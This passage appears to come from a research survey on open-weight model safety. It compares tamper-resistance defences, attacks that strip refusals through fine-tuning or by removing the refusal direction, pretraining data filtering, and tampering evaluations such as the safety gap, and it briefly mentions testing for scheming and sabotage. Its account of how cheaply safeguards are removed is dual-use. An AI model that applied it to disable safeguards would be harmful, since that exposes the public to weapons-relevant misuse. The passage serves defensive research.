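TamperBench, the common test described earlier, allows a fairer comparison because it searches for the strongest version of each attack against each model. Hossain and colleagues found that no defence clearly outperformed the others. Of the five specially trained Llama models they downloaded, TAR had the lowest worst-case harm score, 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, TAR scored only about 0.18 on a broad academic exam, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

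CRL trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart. It did not lower the model's exam score, and it reduced the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Under malicious attacks, the average harm score was 0.85 with or without CRL.

Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. With four of them, harm scores after attack were within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. These four included Booster, which also trains against simulated harmful updates. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and their average harm scores after attack were still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

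The developers may have designed some of these defences for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a mild attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data, and tuned two of the defences against it. After this tuning, Booster cut the mild attack's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. Against the full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82 in every case.

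These results are relevant to newer defences that TamperBench did not include. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) replaces TAR's slow simulated fine-tuning with a second neural network that acts as the attacker. The attacker reads the model's internal activations and generates a low-rank change to the model's weights, intended to make it comply with harmful requests. The two networks take turns training, so the attacker learns to produce more damaging changes and the model learns to prefer refusals even with those changes applied. A separate part of the training preserves general ability. It uses the model without the attacker's changes so that preserving ability and resisting tampering interfere less with each other.

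Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with up to 27 billion weights. After fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful, Llama-3.1-8B answered 38.1% of test requests unsafely if it had been given ordinary safety training, 28.5% if it had been trained with TAR, and 5.9% if it had been trained with AntiDote. They also reported that AntiDote kept harm scores low across most of 52 other attacks, with almost no loss of ability.

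Booster's result in the same test is a good reason for caution about these figures. It scored 8.8%, only three points behind AntiDote, yet it barely helped in TamperBench. A good score in this test is therefore not strong evidence that a defence would survive a determined attacker. The attack was also fairly mild, since even the model without special protection refused or answered safely most of the time. Many of the 52 attacks used clever prompts and did not alter the weights. AntiDote may still be better than its predecessors, but nobody appears to have published an independent retest.

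Researchers are still developing the approach. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) proposes scaling up the attacks that the model faces in training.

### Attacks that need no training

All these defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. In May, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether the attacker needs to in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, using two methods that involve no gradient training. One removes the refusal direction from the weights, and the other supplies the first words of a compliant answer. They trained their own versions of TAR and SEAM and measured how often each model gave a harmful answer.

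| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BeaverTails, no attack | BeaverTails, direction removed | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise the effect across several models and three sets of harmful requests as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. SEAM failed almost completely, as one would expect, because it works by making harmful training destructive and so does nothing when an attacker doesn't train. Supplying the opening words was much weaker by itself and usually added only a few percentage points on the largest model.

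TAR did better. The headline range comes from an attack that tried 96 settings and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. When Kuo and colleagues chose a single setting in advance, the TAR model's rate on BeaverTails was 6%, hardly more than without an attack, whereas SEAM's was 58%. But the TAR model already complied with 29% of requests in the third set, HarmBench, before any attack, which is not "below 10%". The paper also gives two different rates for that model after the attack, 33% and 77%. Its training used simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, shorter than in the original method, and it scored 47.4% on the general exam MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

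*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reached a similar conclusion after testing three other models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard. Defences against harmful fine-tuning were still brittle when the researchers manipulated the prompt or the model's internal activity.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It borrows TAR's idea of simulating an attack, but removes the refusal direction in each round instead of fine-tuning a copy of the model. It then trains the model to make harmful answers improbable even without that direction. Developers can add ART to another defence.

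The "10%-20%" improvement given in the abstract is in percentage points. On a small Gemma model, adding ART lowered the attack's success rate from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR, drops of 16 and 21 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the drops were 20 and 16 points. When the attacker combined both attack methods against the Gemma model, the drops were only 8 and 10 points. The best combination, TAR with ART, still let 67% of attacks succeed on Llama when the refusal direction was removed and 43% after fine-tuning. ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, so training against one kind of tampering gave little protection against the other.

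### What resistance costs an attacker

Casper and colleagues argue that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards. This is hard to dispute for an attacker with unlimited data and training, because training can change every weight, and a long enough attack becomes a way of building a new model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), co-written by some of the developers of RepNoise, says it establishes fundamental limits for defences that try to slow harmful fine-tuning. It suggests cryptography and changes to model architecture as more promising directions. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) likewise argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

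A defence that attackers can break can still be useful if it adds enough time and expense, just as people buy safes that a thief could open in an hour. Tamirisa and colleagues set a natural upper limit on that expense when they excluded attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining. A defence that forced attackers to spend a tenth of that would still be a great success.

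Current defences fall far short of this. Resisting several hundred fine-tuning steps is a large improvement on the five that removed half of Llama 2's refusals, but it adds very little to the attacker's expenses. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Suppose, for illustration, that each fine-tuning step takes two seconds on hardware that costs $3 an hour. An attack of 500 steps then takes about 17 minutes and costs $0.83, and one of 5,000 steps takes nearly three hours and costs about $8. An attacker who tries 40 settings five times each would spend about $170 in the first case and $1,700 in the second. Searching for settings that work therefore raises the cost 200-fold, compared with tenfold for the extra steps. A defence that makes attacks unreliable, as TAR does, may be worth more than the number of steps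 it withstands suggests.

Attackers will choose the cheapest method that works, so raising the cost of fine-tuning achieves little if they can remove the refusal direction from a 70-billion-weight model for under $5. Only one person has to pay, because others can download the modified model. Modifying the largest open-weight models would cost more, since they need far more hardware than the 8-billion-weight models in these studies, but one person could still do it and share the result.

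Getting training data could be another obstacle for an attacker, though Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how hard that would be. The retests suggest that it isn't much of an obstacle to undoing TAR or RepNoise, since harmless text was enough to recover what those methods had suppressed. Access to data would matter more for a model that had never learned the dangerous material.

Partial resistance is easier to justify as protection against accidents, since a business that fine-tunes a model once isn't looking for the one run in five that breaks the safeguard. Qi and colleagues accept that a defence could be worthwhile for this purpose alone if its developers plainly state that limit. CRL's lower harm score after harmless fine-tuning is modest evidence that partial resistance can help, as is Booster's success against the mild attack, which resembles a dataset with a few bad examples that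 nobody noticed. But a tamper-resistant model won't necessarily resist accidents, because 100 harmless examples were enough to undo RepNoise.

The developer also has to weigh how much tamper resistance degrades the model for users who aren't trying to tamper with it. TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by 7 to 13 points in its developers' own tests and by considerably more in TamperBench. The safeguard protects nobody if users who want a capable model choose a competitor's.

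## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

TAR and RepNoise failed largely because the information they were supposed to remove was still in the weights. A developer can avoid this problem by taking dangerous material out of the pretraining text, so that the model never learns it. Fine-tuning may still make the model answer any question about weapons, but its answers won't contain much dangerous information unless the attacker also trains it on the missing material.

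In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. They trained language models from scratch with and without documents on the subject, then measured how hard it was to teach the subject to the filtered models.

### The filter

The filter first searched the text of every document for about 6,000 terms, which a language model had drawn from scientific papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the rest and admit harmless ones, such as public-health advice that mentions pathogens. The classifier needed only 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

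Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a separate phase, with data from higher-quality and more specialised sources. A "strong" filter used the keyword list alone and removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the last phase. A "weak" filter added the classifier in the last phase and removed 4.96% of documents there. The models differed only in their data, so the researchers could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter.

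O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice exam that TAR's developers also used. Models can sometimes pick the right option from its wording, so the researchers added a version that didn't show the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models with circuit breaking, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its activations when the forbidden subject comes up. Filtering had almost no effect on general ability, though the strong filter slightly lowered scores on the MMLU exam.

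### Teaching the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers that the exam questions came from, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The model with circuit breaking soon returned to the unfiltered model's score. The filtered models also learned from the papers but still scored noticeably lower at the end, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, which led the pretraining. The researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. They did not run TAR themselves because of its cost and side effects.

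Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. TAR and RepNoise had failed similar tests, so the unchanged scores are good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

The attack was nevertheless cheap to run. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. Getting the data could be much harder. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and O'Brien and colleagues think a good attack dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset affects the results.

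This obstacle mostly disappears when the data are public. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for protein models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as language models learn patterns in text. This made their largest model, with 3 billion weights, worse at predicting viral proteins but left its performance on other proteins about the same. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences cost less than $80 and restored the lost performance. These tests measured general skill with viral proteins, which is only loosely related to the ability to cause harm.

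### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered model scored close to random guessing without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A filtered model that can search the web could use what it finds in the same way, so filtering gives less protection when the information is easy to look up.

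Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes whenever the model processes the subject, wherever the information came from. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. EleutherAI sees a possible benefit for closed models, since a company could train a model without the knowledge and connect it to a specialist database only for trusted users.

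### Knowledge and attitudes

Filtering has worked less well against general attitudes, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Two 2025 studies, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of Maini's models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

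They suggest this is because a model needs precise facts to answer a technical question, and those facts appear in only a small share of documents, whereas it can be rude or attempt a harmful request without them. Some exposure to toxic text may even help a model recognise what it should refuse. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has produced more durable results for whole fields of science or engineering than for niche scientific topics.

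Removing a subject from the training data doesn't necessarily prevent a developer from teaching the model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then trained the models to refuse medical questions. Removing individual medical words and phrases produced a model that refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably over-refusing on other subjects. When whole documents were removed instead, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the first model had learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. That would be enough to refuse an entire field, but not to allow some questions within it and refuse others.

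### The gpt-oss result

OpenAI reported a less encouraging result in August 2025. It had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data to remove hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

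This conflicts with *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to, because halving the data on a subject is very different from removing nearly all of it. Suppose that a fact appears in *n* documents and the developer keeps each document with probability *k*. The chance that at least one copy remains is

$$1-(1-k)^n$$

If a developer keeps a random half of all documents, a fact that appears in ten of them has a 99.9% chance of remaining in at least one. If the developer keeps only one document in a hundred, the chance is about 10%. The model may learn a fact less well from five documents than from ten, but keeping half the documents still leaves nearly every such fact in the training data.

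The comparison was also less controlled. O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models that happen to perform similarly on general tests. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering may depend heavily on how developers carry it out, but they say precise comparisons are difficult because companies often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much computing they spent on it. (Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* work, so they have some stake in this explanation.)

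Wallace and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading, which is that if extra biology text made little difference before release, an attacker might not gain much by adding more afterwards. They did not test this by giving gpt-oss the documents OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that those documents might have improved the model further.

### Losing harmless text

A filter strict enough to remove most dangerous documents also removes many harmless ones. In the last phase of the *Deep Ignorance* training, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the keyword list had flagged. The researchers used only the keyword list in the main phase, so if the same proportion held there, they discarded about 4% of that phase's documents unnecessarily. EleutherAI was surprised by how little this overfiltering hurt the models and now thinks that filtering too little is the more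 common problem.

However, broad exams can miss damage to neighbouring subjects. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of a web dataset most related to medicine and measured the loss on correct exam answers (higher is worse). For a model with about a billion weights, the loss rose by 1.27 in medicine, as intended, but also by 0.44 in biology, compared with 0.03 in other subjects.

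Rathi and Radford reduced this problem by filtering individual tokens. Their classifier uses the surrounding text to distinguish between meanings of a word, such as "virus" as a disease and "virus" as malicious software. Token filtering also catches short medical passages in documents about other subjects. Such passages can teach a model more than one might expect. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

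The token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. The document-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing a standard unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as hard to undo as unlearning, far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*.

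### Adding resistance during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi went further and used some of the removed documents to train against the unwanted knowledge. At regular intervals during pretraining, their method takes a step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text, then returns to ordinary training on the filtered data. They measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. These are the results for about a billion weights:

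| Defence | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

The twentyfold improvement is large, but 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model. It is also far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two studies set different targets. A model may get better at predicting medical papers by learning how people write them, without learning enough facts to pass an exam. In Glarou and Jaggi's longer attacks, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one well after it reached the target loss.

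*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep sensitive knowledge available to people with a legitimate use for it. The method adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and directs much of what the model learns about that subject into the module. Deleting the virology module gives roughly the same result as filtering virology text from the training data. A company could publish the weights without the module and offer the complete model to approved customers. The model without the module resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one, though the attack used only about half a million tokens.

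Roland and colleagues also found that the effect of filtering grew with model size, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Rathi and Radford saw the same pattern in their language models, as did Maiwald and colleagues in protein models. Larger models learn more from the material, so they lose more without it. Findings differ on whether the loss is also harder to reverse in larger models. Recovery took more resources in Maiwald and colleagues' larger models, but Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less fine-tuning data relative to their pretraining. All these later models are smaller than the 6.9-billion-weight ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and the leading open-weight models are much larger still.

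### What developers say they filter

Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies do basic filtering for safety, and Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the models trained on filtered data. The developers of two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, also left out large amounts of viral data. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could release weights openly.

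Outsiders can rarely check how well this filtering works. When EleutherAI published its account, it knew of no model provider that had described how it filtered its data, how much it removed and how this affected the model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that companies keep their pretraining secret because of competition and concern about copyright. Anthropic published some results that month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by a third, while preserving its useful abilities.

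### Separating attack from defence

Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, such as finding software flaws. Hacking also depends heavily on general abilities. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges, it improved little, and most of its failures came from problems such as poor time management and tool use. If general programming and planning skills account for much of a model's hacking ability, removing documents about hacking won't eliminate it. Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity papers in a module, but they measured how well the model predicted such papers, not how well it could hack.

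Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026, published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that July. It described reducing dangerous abilities through data filtering or later training as "an active research question rather than an established solution". The company hypothesizes that some skills, such as detecting attacks and securing systems, help defenders more, while others, such as evading detection, help attackers more. In August, its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits to work on questions like this. One proposed experiment would train a model on defensive skills and measure how much its offensive skills also improved.

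## Testing models as released and after modification

Most safety tests measure a model as its developer releases it. Testers vary their requests but don't change the weights, which matches what most users of a closed model can do. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also fine-tune it or remove its refusal direction, and these tests don't cover either change. A tampering evaluation tests what a model does after someone has tried to remove its safeguards, but few developers have published one.

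### Fixed weights, changing prompts

A standard refusal test measures the harmfulness rate. If *y*ᵢ is the model's answer to *x*ᵢ, one of *n* harmful requests, and a judge *J* scores it 1 if it is fully harmful and 0 if it isn't, the rate is

$$H(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i;\ \theta)$$

The model's weights are the same for every request. To make the test harder, a tester rewrites the requests to make refusals less likely, then reports the highest compliance rate that any rewriting produced.

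AdvBench, from 2023, and StrongREJECT, from 2024, are two well-known tests of this kind. Dombrowski and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, point out that both concentrate on generic requests, such as help with common crimes. A good score on either is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles requests that could lead to mass casualties. To fill the gap, they wrote 1,111 questions: 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. Llama 3.1 70B, as Meta released it, complied with 39% of the biology questions, so a test on unmodified weights can find problems if it includes the right questions.

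A low harmfulness rate shows that the released model refuses the test requests as worded, but not whether the model could answer them or how much work it would take to get the answers.

In July 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues looked at what the leading open-weight developers had disclosed about safety testing. Meta said it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a short section showing low compliance with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. As far as the researchers knew, neither company had tried to remove the safeguards before testing. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models.

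### Why researchers tested fixed models

The practice is well documented, but the reasons for it are partly guesswork.

Limited access is one likely reason. Users of a closed model can't reach its weights or internal activity. The strongest and most popular models were closed, so researchers probably carried the same methods over to open-weight models. The timing is consistent with this, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo, since Qi and colleagues published their attacks on it soon after customers could fine-tune it.

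Casper and colleagues describe exhaustive testing of tampering attacks as computationally prohibitive, because even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length, learning rate and algorithm. TamperBench tries nine attacks on each of 21 models, with 40 settings per attack. This produces 7,560 tampered versions that each need a safety test, compared with 21 models if none were tampered with.

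Results for unmodified models are also easier to compare. Two laboratories that send the same requests to the same released file should get similar results, whereas retests of TAR showed that reordering an attacker's data can change the outcome. Casper and colleagues say that tampering evaluations have no standard procedures, and that researchers variously measure an attack's size in tokens, steps, computing or effort. No source shows how often these obstacles decided whether researchers tested models as released or after modification.

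The idea that credit went to benchmark scores is mostly inference. Casper and colleagues say that companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models. They add that such work may be a risky investment with limited reward for researchers, since any safeguard will resist tampering only up to a point. Company announcements are consistent with this. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on December 1, it compared the model with 12 others on a dozen tests of coding, science and office work. A company has little commercial reason to publish a tampering test, since even a good result would win few customers and a bad one might lose some.

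Legal risk may also have contributed. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to take action against good-faith safety researchers, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

#### Evidence that people did look

Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models in 2023, and by the end of that year at least five groups had shown that fine-tuning removes refusals. Anyone releasing a model in 2024 could have read these papers, but developers were slow to use their methods in testing before release.

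Developers also sometimes test versions of models that don't refuse requests, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss in 2025. In March 2025 Bowen and colleagues, an overlapping group at FAR.AI, had called on AI companies to report safety results from both before and after adding safeguards.

A developer can quite easily test a version without refusals by using the model as it was before safety training. This gives a fair idea of what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. It doesn't show how hard getting past them would be, and it can miss abilities that an attacker adds by further training.

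### How a tampering evaluation works

A tampering evaluation has four steps:

1. **Choose the attacker's budget.** The tester decides how much computing, data and skill the attacker has, and how many attempts. A business that fine-tunes once needs a different test from a group that can afford hundreds of runs.
2. **Modify the model.** The tester makes several copies and tampers with each in a different way, such as fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data or removing the refusal direction.
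3. **Measure willingness and ability.** The tester counts how often each copy complies with dangerous requests, then checks separately what it knows or can do. Without the second measurement, a wrecked model that agrees to everything would look dangerous.
4. **Compare.** The tester sets the most harmful copy beside the original model. A developer deciding whether to release also compares it with models that people can already get.

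If *A*ᵦ is the set of modifications that an attacker with budget *b* can afford, the quantity of interest is

$$H_b(\theta) = \max_{a \in A_b} H\big(a(\theta)\big)$$

Nobody can try every modification in the set, so the highest rate a tester finds is a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve. A better attack may turn up after release. A larger budget cannot lower the true maximum, because the attacker can still use every method that a smaller budget allows.

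Modifications other than fine-tuning can also impair safety, even when people make them for ordinary reasons. Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting some of the weights), quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) and merging two models. They found that no existing framework covers the whole range of modifications. They also worry that weak tests could reward developers for superficial safeguards, because a model trained to withstand only the expected attack would pass.

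### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues' safety gap puts a number on the comparison with the original model. If *C* is a model's compliance rate and *K* its accuracy on the WMDP exam, with primes for the tampered model, the gap is

$$G = C'K' - CK$$

As released, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model tested, complied with 3% of the biology questions and got 85% of the biology exam right, for a score of 0.03 × 0.85, or about 0.03. After fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, it complied with 80% of the questions and still got 85% of the exam right, which raised its score by about 0.65, to 0.68.

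The table applies the same calculation to several of their models, using whichever of their removal methods gave each model its highest biology score.

| Model | As released | Safeguards removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
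| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Tests on the released models would have ranked the two Qwen models in the wrong order. The tiny model scored about twice as high as the large one because it refused almost nothing, but with safeguards removed, the large model scored more than twice as high as the tiny one. Similarly, the smallest and largest Llama models looked almost equally harmless as released, although they differed greatly in knowledge.

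A small gap between a model's scores before and after modification can mean that its safeguards are durable, or that it had hardly any to remove. Llama 3.1 70B has a smaller gap than the 8B model only because it already complied with so many of the questions. Someone deciding whether to release a model should therefore care more about its score without safeguards than about the gap. The gap is more useful for judging how misleading the ordinary safety test was.

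The 405B result is probably too low, because Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't produce a good version of that model with the refusal direction removed. Removing that direction brought the 8B and 70B models to at least 98% compliance. At full compliance, the 405B model would have scored 0.85. When they used the same method at each size, fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples, the gap was 0.32 at 1 billion weights, 0.53 at 8 billion and 0.65 at 405 billion.

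#### How far to trust the score

Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as the mostly harmless exam questions. If it is worse at the dangerous ones, the score is too high. A better test would use realistic dangerous requests and have experts check the answers, but Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk.

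The exam also did not detect a loss of quality. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples left the 8B model's biology accuracy at 73% but lowered its score on open-ended trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.70. Removing the refusal direction barely changed the trivia score, which was 0.92. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions would have thought the two tampered models were equally capable.

Fine-tuning can also damage safety training by accident. The researchers fine-tuned the 8B model on 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, many of them refusals of harmful requests. Its compliance with the biology questions rose from 0% to 86%, compared with 73% after the 51 harmful examples. A customer therefore can't assume that a dataset will preserve refusals just because it includes some. The comparison doesn't show that safe answers do more damage than harmful ones, because the two datasets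 differ greatly in size.

#### When a tester can skip the tampering

Removing refusals left these models' exam scores almost unchanged. A developer could therefore have estimated the worst case without tampering, by measuring the released model's knowledge and assuming it would comply with every request. This takes almost no effort and would have given 0.85 for the 405B model, a more cautious estimate than the measured 0.68.

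Testing only the released model with multiple-choice questions fails when a developer has tried to suppress the knowledge itself. TAR lowered Llama's biology score to 28%, but the most successful attack raised it back to 68%, so the test would have missed most of what an attacker could recover. A developer who claims to have removed an ability needs to try to restore it, by fine-tuning on both related material and unrelated text.

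Casper and colleagues cite Che and colleagues (2025), among others, as evidence that modification can bring out harmful behaviour and abilities in models that look relatively safe as released. Testing with prompts alone can miss these because the model refuses or appears to lack the knowledge. Casper and colleagues also cite that study as evidence that a safeguard can withstand some kinds of tampering and fail against others, which a test using a single attack can miss. SEAM, for example, resisted harmful fine-tuning but failed when an attacker removed the refusal direction.

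### Measuring during the attack

Most tampering evaluations test a model before and after the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, argue that this doesn't show how long the safeguards lasted. A model that fails after 400 steps is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, though both may end up with the same score.

They measure a model every 100 steps of a 500-step attack. At each point *t* they multiply its safety, *S*, which is its error rate on the WMDP biology exam, by its capability, *K*, which is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds up these products over the attack. On the 0-to-1 scale of their results, it amounts to the average:

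$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,K(t)\,dt$$

Suppose capability stays at 0.6 throughout and safety drops from 0.7 to 0.3 when the safeguard fails. A model whose safeguard fails at step 400 scores 0.37, and one whose safeguard fails at step 50 scores 0.20. Testing only at the end would give both models 0.18.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models, including three Llama 3 8B models with special defences. The best of these three scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. That difference is too small to mean much, because each test used only 100 questions, which gives each accuracy score a standard error of up to five percentage points. The undefended model was also a slightly newer version of Llama.

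The TAR model came last, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety score was high, at 0.917, probably because the model failed to give usable answers. It answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, while guessing would give 25%. Its average capability of 0.144 and its poor exam results in TamperBench fit this explanation.

The measure has two weaknesses as a guide to release. It tests knowledge but not willingness, so a model that lost every refusal in the first few steps could still score well if it knew little biology. It also penalises a model whose general ability collapses during the attack, though a defender might want that, and self-destructing models are designed to do it. The capability worth protecting is what the model has before an attack. Recording results throughout an attack is still a good idea, since Dahlgren and Muhamed found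 that models sometimes recovered temporarily before getting worse again, and a single measurement taken at that point could mislead.

### Two tests that informed a release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. This goes further than removing refusals. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to work as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

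The tampered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" in both fields under its own risk framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on refusals lasting. OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove them and tested what the model could do without them. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so the test was demanding by the standards of the time.

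But the result may not hold over time. The weights are permanent, while training methods and the tools around a model keep improving, so someone attacking gpt-oss in late 2026 may get more out of it than OpenAI did. The study also covered only two fields, omitting others such as fraud and abuse, and OpenAI was evaluating its own product. The same argument would not support releasing a model that did cross the "High" level after tampering, at least until other open-weight models had crossed it too.

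Thinking Machines used three kinds of test to assess Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, including a fine-tuning study to find their worst-case capabilities. The company's own evaluations covered dangerous knowledge and whether the models could use it, direct requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

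Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI, which built the safety gap toolkit, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Outside testing partly answers the objection to a company testing itself, although the company still made the final judgment.

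Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. (The next section discusses this standard, known as marginal risk.) It based the conclusion on all the tests together, so it is hard to tell how much the fine-tuning study contributed. The company also accepted that staying behind the frontier was not enough to rule out added risk. It considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

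### What other developers report

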